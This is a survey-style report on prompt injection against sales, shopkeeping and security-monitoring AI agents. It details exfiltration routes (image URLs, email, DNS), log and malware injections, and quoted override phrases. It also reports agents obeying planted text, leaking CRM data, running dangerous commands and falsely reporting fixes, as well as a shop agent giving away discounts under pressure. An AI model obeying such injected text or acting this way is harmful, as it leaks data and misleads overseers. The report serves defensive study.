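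The benchmark is also less adaptive than it may seem. Damianakis and Psounis point out that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition. People adapted those attacks to the models in the competition, not to the newer models that developers now test with them. Damianakis and Psounis also quote Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card, in which Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

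### What a breakable detector is still worth

Supporters of detectors can reply that few people face attackers like those in these studies. A real attacker rarely knows the user's exact request, cannot reset the agent after every failure, risks getting caught with each one, and may give up if a target takes hundreds of attempts.

Suppose 2% of an attacker's emails would succeed against an agent without a detector, so that one success takes 50 emails on average. With a detector that blocks 80% of the emails, including 80% of those that would have worked, the attacker needs 250 on average, and about 200 of them raise an alarm. A company that already gets 1,000 false alarms a day could easily overlook 200 more spread over a month. It is much more likely to notice them if it groups alarms by sender or requested action.

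Attackers can practise elsewhere, which weakens this argument. Anyone can download PIGuard or Prompt Guard and revise a text until it passes, without triggering an alarm at the target company. An attacker with an open model and a benchmark can rehearse much of the rest of the attack. AutoPI needs about 0.6 seconds of a graphics card's time per attempt on Qwen3.6-35B, so 529 attempts take around five minutes. Rehearsed attacks may fail on a different agent, but some transfer. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

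Public benchmark scores therefore understate the value of detectors that outsiders can't copy or query, and overstate the value of public ones. The attacker's potential gain also matters. Someone who sends the same crude injection to thousands of companies will probably move on when a detector blocks it, but someone who could get a large transfer out of a single payment agent has reason to send 250 emails.

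## Case reports from sales and outreach agents

Companies want strangers to write to them, so they can't keep sales agents away from text that outsiders control. Prospects fill in contact forms, answer emails and write their own LinkedIn profiles, and an agent that sorts leads (possible customers) or drafts outreach has to read all of this. Many such agents can also send follow-up messages and work inside a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a sales team keeps its leads, contacts and deals.

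In *ForcedLeak*, Willison describes one of the cases below as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three makes an agent much safer, but a sales agent needs all of them. It uses the CRM to tell new prospects from old customers, and email to contact them.

For each case, we ask which of the four detection points introduced earlier (the input, the model's activations, the proposed action and the logs) could have caught the manipulation. We infer most of the answers from how the detection methods work, because the people who found these problems were attacking agents rather than comparing detectors.

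### LinkedIn profiles that rewrote recruiters' messages

In 2025 Cameron Mattis, whom NDTV describes as a Stripe executive, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model to include a flan recipe in its message to him. He later posted screenshots of a recruiter's message that described a job opportunity and then gave a full flan recipe. In May 2026 a software developer who goes by tmuxvim tried something similar and, according to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*, then received recruitment messages in mock Old English that addressed the developer as "My Lord".

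In both cases the injection entered through a public profile that its owner was entitled to edit. The agent apparently wrote to a candidate, as its operator wanted, but the candidate controlled part of the message. The recipients noticed because they had planted the text and were waiting for it to work.

Both accounts rest on the users' own screenshots. The Daily Dot reported that when someone asked Mattis whether his post was satire, he said it wasn't and that the recruiter had "admitted as much", but this is only Mattis's account of what the recruiter told him. NDTV went too far in treating the recipe as clear proof that an AI system had written the message, since a recruiter with a sense of humour could have read the profile and pasted one in. Still, the simpler explanation is that a model followed the instruction. Models follow planted instructions fairly often in tests, and a request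 for a recipe is harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have no reason to refuse it.

An input detector would have had a good chance of catching this injection, because career descriptions don't normally contain sentences addressed to language models. A false alarm would do little harm, since the system could leave out the profile and send a less personal message. A check on the proposed action would have been less likely to catch the injection. The agent was supposed to message this person, so a rule about tools or recipients would have allowed it, and only a check of the draft itself could have found the recipe.

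A recipe is easy to spot in a draft. But a profile that got the agent to quote a higher salary range, or to describe the candidate as already shortlisted, would produce a message that looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the job's terms. The sender could find such errors by comparing logged messages with the approved terms, though probably only after a candidate had replied.

Mattis guessed that the recruiter had collected his email address from other sources. If so, the text passed through at least two services. LinkedIn hosted the instruction but didn't run the model that followed it, and the email provider carried the resulting email but never received the profile. Only the operator of the outreach tool had both the profile and the email, so only the operator could have compared them.

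### ForcedLeak

The instructions in the LinkedIn profiles changed only the wording of a message. In July 2025 Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, found that attackers could use similar text to extract customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with its CRM system. The flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affected any organisation using Agentforce with the Web-to-Lead feature switched on.

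Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's website and turns each submission into a CRM record. According to Noma's account, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum in *ForcedLeak*, the form suited an attacker because its description field accepts 42,000 characters, while the fields for names, company and email accept 40 or 80. Noma entered a short list of questions in that field. One was harmless, another asked for the email addresses of the company's other leads, and the last item asked the agent to end its answer with an image hosted elsewhere.

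Nothing happened until a researcher, playing an employee, asked the agent to look at the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft a reply. The agent then searched the CRM for the addresses and put them in the image's URL. A browser has to request an image before displaying it, and this request sent the addresses to Noma's server without any employee clicking a link.

A browser rule should have prevented the last step, because it let Salesforce's pages load images only from a list of approved domains. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

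Noma wrote both the injection and the employee's request, and refined the request during the research. The request told the agent to answer the lead's questions, which made the planted questions part of the task. As in the AutoDojo tests, an injection is harder to tell apart from the task when the request lets outside text determine the action. A judge that knew this employee's request might therefore have accepted most of the list and objected only to the image. The injection would have been easier to tell apart if the employee had asked for a one-line summary of the lead. The scenario is realistic because salespeople do answer leads' questions, but Noma didn't measure how often ordinary requests would trigger the attack.

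An input detector could have caught the planted text when the form arrived or when the agent read the record, perhaps weeks later. Even a simple rule against web-page code in a lead's description would have stopped Noma's version, although an attacker could rewrite the text to avoid it. Because such text can stay in the database until someone asks about the lead, Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for odd instructions or formatting.

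The agent's actions were better evidence of the attack than the text was. An employee had asked about one lead, and the agent looked up the addresses of many. A rule limiting each database query to the record named in the request would have stopped this query, however the attacker had worded the instructions. The rule would need to allow for broader requests, such as a manager asking for all leads from last month. Investigators could also have found the search afterwards in the log of database queries, but perhaps not the theft itself, because the employee's browser made the final request, outside the agent's tool calls. Only Salesforce or its model supplier could have read the model's activations.

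Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days. It regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* also reported. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

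This fix restricts where data can go and doesn't try to detect the planted text. In the terms used earlier, it addresses harm but not presence or compliance, so an agent could still read the list of questions, obey it and collect the addresses. Rewording the injection doesn't get past such a rule, but a sales agent can send data out in several ways, and the rule restricts only the ones it covers.

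### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

In April 2026, Capsule Security, another company that protects AI agents, demonstrated an attack that used one of the other ways to get data out. The attack, called PipeLeak, also started with a lead form on an Agentforce customer's website and took effect when an employee asked the agent about the lead. The agent then fetched CRM records with its normal lookup function and emailed them to an outside address. It could do this for many leads at once. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't prevent this, because the data leaves in an email that the agent has permission to send.

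ShareLeak, which Capsule published at the same time, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming. The attacker filled in the comment field of a public SharePoint form with text that imitated a system message, so that the model would treat it as instructions from the operator.

Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents. A week later Microsoft published an entry for it, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. According to Capsule, Salesforce had not published an advisory or requested a catalogue entry for PipeLeak by the time the research came out. Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that, by default, agents now ask a person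 to confirm email actions.

Sources disagree about how effective these fixes are. Claw Times claims that Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, while Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) lists the flaw as patched. The Claw Times claim is weakly supported. The article calls the patch four months old when its own dates make it three, and a demonstration from before November can't show whether a January patch works. Outsiders also have trouble checking the patch because Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's servers and the catalogue entry gives no version number to compare.

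Salesforce worded its statement carefully and claims less than a reader might assume. Fixing one scenario doesn't establish whether a differently worded lead or another tool would have the same result. Capsule has a commercial reason to stress this limitation, since it launched its product and announced its funding along with the research. The limitation is still real, because neither company claims that its model can now tell a lead's text from an instruction.

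The confirmation step makes a person the detector at the third point. That person would probably stop the crude version of PipeLeak, because they would see an email full of other customers' details addressed to a stranger. But if a team's agents send 500 emails a day and each confirmation takes 20 seconds, the team spends nearly three hours a day on approvals, almost all of them for harmless messages. Some teams will start approving emails without reading them, and others will turn the default off. An automatic check that asks for confirmation only when an email contains records unrelated to its recipient would give people far fewer messages to read.

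Help Net Security's report mentions no safeguard that raised an alarm before the data left in either attack. The data did leave in Capsule's tests, so no safeguard blocked it in time. A warning could still have been logged, but without holding the email it would have helped only the investigators.

Researchers at Cato AI Labs used AI agents to write and test malicious emails against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and found three ways to extract confidential data. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions did not stop any of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot isn't a sales agent, but the result matches the laboratory tests in which attackers revised their texts until a detector let them through.

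### SalesBleed and the limits of closing exits

In September 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of a third agent-security company, disclosed SalesBleed, an attack that bypassed the fix for ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes how the attack began, like ForcedLeak, with hidden instructions in a Web-to-Lead form. When an agent later processed the record, it collected company names and deal sizes and sent them out through DNS, the system that computers use to look up website names. This route evaded Salesforce's trusted-address control, which removes suspicious links from an agent's output. Zenity had reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

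All three attacks on Agentforce entered through a lead form:

| Attack | Made public | How the data left | What Salesforce changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Image request to an expired but trusted domain | Secured the domain and restricted web destinations |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Email sent by the agent | Fixed the reported scenario and made confirmation of emails the default |
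| SalesBleed | September 2026 | DNS lookups | Closed the bypass of the web restriction |

In all three cases the agent read text written by a stranger, followed the instructions in it and queried more of the database than the employee's task required. A detector that checked these queries could have caught each attack, however the attacker planned to get the data out. Zenity notes that it could have requested any data the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. Limiting the tool to the lead under review would have reduced the damage even if every detector had failed.

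Restricting destinations still made these attacks harder, because each attacker had to find a second flaw besides the injection. Noma needed an expired domain, and Zenity needed an unusual channel. Salesforce could close each of those flaws completely once it knew about them, but no one has managed to do that with the injection itself.

### Project Vend and pressure without injected text

An agent that can set prices can also lose money without leaking anything. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a travel-booking agent revealed card data and sold a trip for $0 after a simple prompt injection. Anthropic's Project Vend showed that customers may not need an injection to cause such losses.

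For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Many customers asked for discounts. Claudius handed out numerous codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

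Customers manipulated the agent through ordinary conversation, and it responded by issuing a discount code or changing a price. Anthropic and Andon Labs noticed because they were studying the shop and could read its messages and accounts. A company with thousands of customers and no researchers watching might have noticed only its poor margins.

An input detector would be of little use here, because customers normally ask for discounts and flagging every such request would flag much of ordinary commerce. Reading activations wouldn't obviously help either, because methods like TaskTracker look for instructions that have slipped in from outside material, whereas a shopkeeping agent is supposed to respond to its customers. Software that held any proposed sale below the item's cost could have caught most of the losses, whether the customer flattered the agent, wore it down or just asked. The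 shop's records could also have revealed a customer who never paid full price.

Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. For the project's second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent, Claudius, a CRM system and better stock records that showed what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and decided whether to grant requests for lenient treatment.

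The shop did better, and losing weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after Seymour became chief executive. But Seymour approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Part of the generosity had moved to refunds and credits, so an operator who tracked only discounts would have concluded that Seymour had nearly solved the problem. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Seymour.

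False claims of authority still sometimes worked. During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius that he had been elected to the job himself. A person could have checked this by asking Anthropic, and a fixed list of people with authority over the shop would have made asking unnecessary.

Anthropic changed the models, tools, procedures and management at about the same time, so the second phase can't show how much each change contributed. The customers were also unusual because they worked for the company that built the model, knew it was an experiment and enjoyed testing the agent. Ordinary shoppers might pressure the agent less, while fraudsters would pressure it harder and in private. Controlled experiments on persuasion can better measure which kinds of pressure work.

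### Attempts that nobody reports

Case reports can't show how often sales agents are attacked. Mattis had a story because the recipe arrived, but someone who plants the same line and receives only normal messages has nothing to report. Nobody knows how many people have tried, so the two viral successes could have come from ten attempts or ten thousand.

The security firms' reports have a similar gap, because researchers publish the attacks that worked. Their cases are also demonstrations. Cato, for example, knew of no customers affected by the flaws it found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public records can make such demonstrations look like real attacks. The title of an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), suggests that thieves took data from companies, but the entry's AI-written summary describes vulnerabilities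 that Capsule discovered. A count of attacks that included such entries would be inflated by research findings.

Some demonstrations are further from real use. In *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs attacked a customer-service agent it had built as a replica of one that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. The agent started work on any incoming email, regardless of the sender, and emailed customer data from Salesforce to the attacker. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called the report sobering, but admitted an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' announcements because so many are overhyped. That suspicion is reasonable when whoever finds a flaw also sells the remedy. However, Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products in response to ForcedLeak, ShareLeak and SalesBleed, which they would have been very unlikely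 to do if the flaws weren't real. These patches confirm that the attacks were possible, but not whether criminals had already used them.

Attacks that a safeguard caught are even harder to count. If a filter drops a poisoned lead before any agent reads it, the attacker receives no data, the employee sees nothing odd and the vendor has no reason to issue a statement. The filter might have stopped thousands of such leads or none. Salesforce or one of its large customers could learn more by running a detector over stored lead descriptions and having people check the alarms. This would count the planted instructions that had reached the database, but it would miss leads that contained only plausible false information.

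## Experiments and case reports from security monitoring

Companies now use language models to sort alerts and write up incidents in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams and software that review an organisation's security alerts and logs. Like sales agents, these security agents read text written by strangers, but they read attackers' text in particular because their job is to record what attackers send.

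### How attacker-written text reaches a SOC agent

Suppose someone sends a company's website a request that contains a database command. The firewall detects the SQL injection, blocks it and writes a log record with the time, the sender's network address, the page requested, the text the sender's browser uses to identify itself (the user agent) and the firewall's decision. A central log system (SIEM) collects this record along with those from other machines, and one of its rules raises an alert. The SOC agent takes the alert, searches for related records and reads them into its context. It then closes the alert as harmless or passes it to a human analyst. It may also summarise the incident or recommend a response.

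The sender wrote the page address and the user agent in that record, while the firewall added the time and the decision. Attackers also choose the usernames they try, the website names their malware looks up and the headers of their emails. Blocking the request doesn't keep the attacker's text from the agent, because the firewall logs blocked requests too. The company can't simply delete that text, since it is the evidence of the attack.

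*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's conference poster from Salesforce, lists four things an attacker can gain this way: suppressed alerts, decoy investigations, an agent that can't finish its analysis, and tool calls of the attacker's choosing. Suppression is the hardest to catch with the methods that suit sales agents. A rule can hold a suspicious email or database query before it goes through, but an attacker who wants an alert closed doesn't need the agent to do anything unusual.

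### Forty-eight tests on simulated logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often text inside a log changes a model's judgement. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, three tasks: label a log as benign or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. A program generated 200 logs per task, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection. In each of those 120, the program added a prompt injection to one field that an attacker could have written.

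The injections were of four kinds: plain commands for the model to ignore its instructions, notes falsely attributed to a SOC administrator, text imitating the end of the log followed by a final verdict, and instructions disguised as encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang tested each kind of injection with no defence and with three simple defences. Field tags mark where each value starts and ends, and come with a warning to the model that the values are untrusted. The keyword filter adds a program that blanks out likely injections before the model reads them. Fixed output keeps the tags and makes the model choose from set labels or prewritten sentences. Three tasks, four injections and four defence settings gave 48 conditions.

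An attack on the labelling task succeeded if the model called a malicious log benign. A recommendation failed if it advised no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as corrupted if it left out the attack, followed the injected instruction or wrongly concluded that the log was benign. The table gives the percentage of malicious logs on which each attack succeeded.

| Task and injection | No defence | Field tags | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed output |
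|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, plain override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label, forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, plain override | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Response, plain override | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Response, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Response, forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

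The table omits the instructions disguised as encoded data because they never worked. They still serve as a rough control because the model judged every malicious log containing them correctly. The 68% and 96% figures therefore come from the injections, not from an inability to recognise the attacks.

Plain overrides, which tell the model to ignore previous instructions, never suppressed a label in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. They also wrote a program that imitates a model's behaviour using older published results, and it predicted that overrides would suppress 92% of malicious logs when the model had no defences. A security operations centre that tests its agent only with plain overrides will therefore learn very little.

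Averaged over all tasks and injections, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with fixed output, the strongest of the three defences. But half of the injections hardly ever work, and a sensible attacker wouldn't use them. For false authority and forged structure alone, fixed output cut the average success rate from 50.5% to 23.5%. Even with fixed output, an attacker who picked the better of these two injections for each task would suppress a third of labels and corrupt 38% of summaries.

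False authority also corrupted more labels with fixed output (33%, or 40 logs) than with field tags alone (15%, or 18 logs), too large a difference to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forged role changes the model's decision more easily when it has only two answers to choose from, but this is doubtful because they list "suspicious" as a third permitted label. Overrides corrupted 15% of summaries with the keyword filter and 5% with tags alone, perhaps because the filter deletes the stock phrase the model uses to recognise an attack but leaves the rest of the attack in place.

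These rates apply to one old model reading synthetic logs. Real log systems cut off long fields and rewrite odd characters, which could break an injection or help it. A newer model may well resist these texts. But nobody revised the texts after a failure, and the earlier tests with adaptive attackers showed how much such revision matters. The main tables also omit results for the 80 harmless logs in each condition, so they don't show whether a defence made the model treat ordinary traffic as malicious.

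### Summaries that leave the attack out

A SOC can catch false "benign" labels by searching for malicious logs that the agent called benign, but this search fails for summaries. Forged structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, yet none of them contained what Pandey and Bhujang counted as an explicit benign label. Instead, the model left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act.

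Across all summary conditions, about 500 of 1,920 summaries were corrupted, and only 36 of those had an explicit benign label. A check for the label would miss roughly 93% of the corrupted summaries. The true miss rate might be somewhat lower, because the one corrupted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print describes its log as "classified as benign". Their scoring must have looked for something narrower than the word, and a simple word search would have caught that example. However, a word search can't detect information that a summary leaves out.

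To find an omission, software has to compare the summary with the record. In the printed example, the log contained an obvious SQL injection, which ordinary detection rules have been able to detect for decades. A SOC could require every summary to mention each rule that fired, and send any summary that doesn't to an analyst. An attacker can't stop such a rule from firing by adding instructions to the log. This check would only help with attacks that the rules already detect, but those include the embarrassing cases in which a model gives a harmless explanation for something the firewall had blocked.

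Reading the agent's reasoning is a less reliable way to detect manipulation. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence* describes a triage agent built at Microsoft for tests that change one piece of evidence at a time. Changing a single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the reasoning stayed coherent, so the reasoning did not reveal the bad decision. Wilson recommends measuring wrongly closed alerts before wrongly escalated ones. An analyst can correct a wrong escalation but may never see an alert that the agent wrongly closes.

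### Agents that investigate and run commands

GPT-4o-mini had no tools in those tests. Agents that can search computers and run commands give attackers more to exploit, and their responses depend heavily on the operator's instructions.

In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Yusuke Nakajima of the Japanese firm NTT DATA (not the Nakajima who suggested the known-answer test) attacked agents that use Velociraptor, an open-source forensics tool, to investigate a compromised computer. Nakajima placed the injection in a scheduled task on that computer. It imitated the end of the tool's output and was worded as an administrator's order to report that no threat existed. Nakajima tested it on four models with four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each.

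When the request was a casual one for a quick look, the attack hid the malicious task from Qwen3-235B, an open Alibaba model, in 98% of trials. It never succeeded when the request set out the steps and required a verdict, reasons and indicators in a strict format. The same change cut the attack's success rate from as much as 96% to 12% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and from at most 34% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The slides give the rate with the detailed request as about 0% for all models, which understates the result for gpt-oss-120B.

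The contrast with Pandey and Bhujang's fixed output is weaker than it looks, because Nakajima's strict request changed the instructions as well as the format and asked for reasons, which a bare label doesn't include. The injection also demanded a particular sentence that didn't fit the required format. An attacker who knew the format could ask for a false verdict that fits it, and nobody has reported how well that would work. Nakajima recommends restricting the agent's privileges, but points out that this only stops the attacker from running commands. An agent with read-only access can still be persuaded to overlook a finding.

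*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems, a different job from sorting alerts but one that uses similar records. The benchmark has ten harmless records and 32 logs and error reports containing injected instructions, most of them disguised as advice on fixing the error. The agents could read the records and issue commands, which the test software intercepted. Shah ran each record five times on eight models, with a prompt that allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems.

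| Model | Ran the injected command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran one on harmless logs | Noticed the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 | 16% | 58% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% | 80% |
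| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 72% |

Some of these agents run dangerous commands even when nobody is attacking them. The harmless logs include reports of resolved incidents, with the commands used to resolve them, and Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on these logs. Opus's 16% rate on injected logs can't be attributed to the attack, because it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless ones. Sonnet's 19% probably can, at least in part, because it ran none on the harmless logs. It refused the attacker's exact commands but, after reading them, seems to have chosen dangerous ones of its own.

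Noticing an injection didn't reliably prevent harm. In one case, Gemini called a record suspicious and removed the attacker's web address from the command, but then ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. An alarm that triggers when the model mentions an attack would have gone off here, but the command would still have needed blocking.

Adding one sentence that told the agents to report their findings and not carry out fixes made a large difference in Shah's tests. With it, no agent ran a dangerous command on the harmless logs, and every model except Llama ran the injected command in under 2% of trials. Llama still ran it in 30%. Removing the agents' tools would prevent such commands more reliably than the instruction does.

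Shah also ran commercial detectors over the same records. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 injections, the one with the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", and Google's Model Armor flagged none. ProtectAI's classifier flagged one and raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's guardrail doesn't inspect tool results, so it would have missed everything. (Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently.)

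According to Shah, the detectors flagged the same injections when the surrounding log was removed, though Shah gives no counts for that test. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently make an instruction look like routine operations text. This fits Liu's finding that detectors work best on inputs like those they were trained on. A harder problem is that real error reports also contain instructions for fixing the error, so a detector that flagged every instruction would be useless to an engineer.

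### Malware that carries text for AI analysts

Like logs, the malware that SOC analysts examine contains attacker-written material, and some analysts now ask a language model to read its code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described what its researchers called the first attempt they had seen to exploit this practice. Someone in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files. The program contained a message telling any AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware.

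The message didn't work on either of the OpenAI models that Check Point Research tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both went on analyzing the code. The program seemed unfinished, since it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. "In the wild" here means that the file turned up on VirusTotal, not that it had infected a victim. It may have been a prototype, an experiment or a joke.

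SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analysed Mac malware that steals browser data and stored passwords and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the malware with high confidence to a group of operations aligned with North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures. They imitate messages from the software that runs an AI analyst, apparently to make the model stop, shorten or refuse its analysis.

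Gaslight is working malware, not a researcher's demonstration. But SentinelLABS used only static analysis, which examines a file without running it, and its report names no victims and no model that the messages fooled. On 23 June, no static scanner on VirusTotal had flagged the file. This isn't evidence of whether the fake messages work, because those scanners don't follow written instructions.

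A stopped analysis is also easier to notice than a falsified one. If a model stops partway through a file, the SOC knows it has no verdict and can send the file to a person. The danger is software that records an unfinished analysis as clean or gives up after a few retries. SentinelLABS mentions two other cases with similar aims. The security firm Socket found a fake instruction at the start of a password stealer called Hades, and leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string meant to make Claude Code refuse to read it.

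### GhostJacking and Friendly Fire

At the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026, the Israeli company Tenet demonstrated attacks through logs and alerts that it calls GhostJacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the first, in which an attacker sends a company's website a request that the firewall of Cloudflare, a large web-security provider, blocks and records. The request's user-agent field contains text made to look like a scanner's report of a faulty setting. When an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent "fixes" the setting by pointing the company's web address at the attacker's server, then reports the problem as resolved.

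SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reported that the attack worked nine times out of ten on Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with Shah's, where the same model ran none of the injected commands in 160 trials. The two set-ups differed, however. Tenet's agent was explicitly assigned to resolve problems, and Tenet had reason to look for wording that worked, while Shah's texts were fixed. In another test, Tenet had one AI agent write attacks against a second, whose refusals revealed which wording it would accept.

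Two more attacks used Datadog and Sentry, services that record software errors. Websites often expose the keys that let anyone submit a report to these services, and Tenet found more than 2,700 for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. An attacker can use one to file a fake error report with a fake remedy. An engineer's agent then reads the report and runs the attacker's program. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, can read the fake report first and present the remedy as its own conclusion, which a coding agent then trusts.

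PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that all the reported attacks took place in controlled tests. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports Tenet's claim that, in an earlier experiment, AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran its harmless test code after reading a fake bug report. If the claim is true, the weakness exists in ordinary companies as well as laboratories, but the experiment doesn't show that criminals exploit it. Sentry responded by filtering out the specific text Tenet had used, but different wording would presumably get past the filter.

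Press coverage exaggerated the number of vulnerable companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the share that use the products, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the logs and change settings. SC Media reports that Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. The real number may be higher, because outsiders can't see every company's agents, but there is no evidence that it is half.

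In an experiment known as Friendly Fire, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted piece of open-source software for security problems. Instructions hidden in the software made the agents run the attacker's code on the user's computer, and the agents' built-in safeguards didn't stop it. This was also a proof of concept, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

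Milanov and Khlaaf draw a much broader conclusion, that AI agents are unfit for national security and other critical work. They advise against using any agent that reads untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code, or if people use its output to make security decisions. Every SOC agent meets that description, since attackers write the evidence it reads. Many others, including David C at the National Cyber Security Centre, share their premise that a model can't firmly separate data from instructions. But whether an agent is worth using also depends on what it can do and what the SOC would otherwise miss. An agent that only ranks alerts for overworked analysts does less damage when fooled than one that can redirect a company's website.

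### Marking sources, citing evidence and reviewing closures

Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing where each piece of text came from at every step, so that nobody mistakes an attacker's words for an analyst's. Their field tags, a simple version of this, cut the rate at which false authority suppressed labels from 68% to 15%, but forged structure still corrupted 75% of summaries because attackers can imitate tags. They also recommend, but didn't test, escaping raw text, which means replacing the characters that could close a tag. Escaping would stop conventional software from misreading the field, but a model might still react to a forged verdict inside it.

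Source marks are more dependable when ordinary software enforces them. A program can track which field a value came from regardless of its content, so it can block a user-agent string from triggering a change to a company's web address. The mark must also stay with the text when an agent rewrites it. If Seer restates a fake error report as its own finding, a mark on the original report is useless unless Seer's answer carries it too.

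Another proposal is to make the agent cite specific fields for every benign verdict. Suppose it closes an alert because the sender is on an approved list. If the citation leads to the company's own list, the software can confirm it. If it leads to a user agent that claims the approval, the software can reject the verdict without judging how convincing the claim is. This would deal well with the false authority that did so much damage in the labelling tests. (Why such claims also work on people is a separate question.)

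Harmless traffic often has no better evidence than what the visitor wrote in the request, such as the page address and user agent, and the company may know nothing else about that visitor. A strict rule would send many of those alerts to people, and a loose one would let the agent cite the attacker's text again. Citations also can't show what the agent left out, which was the main problem with summaries. None of the published tests here measures how many wrong closures the rule would prevent or how many extra alerts it would create.

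Human review before an alert is closed catches errors that software rules don't cover, but it takes time. If an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst spends two minutes on each, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, and the agent saves little work. Milanov and Khlaaf add that people who approve such decisions under time pressure tend to trust the machine and stop looking closely. Pandey and Bhujang's narrower advice, to treat the model's output as advisory for high-severity detections, is easier to follow.

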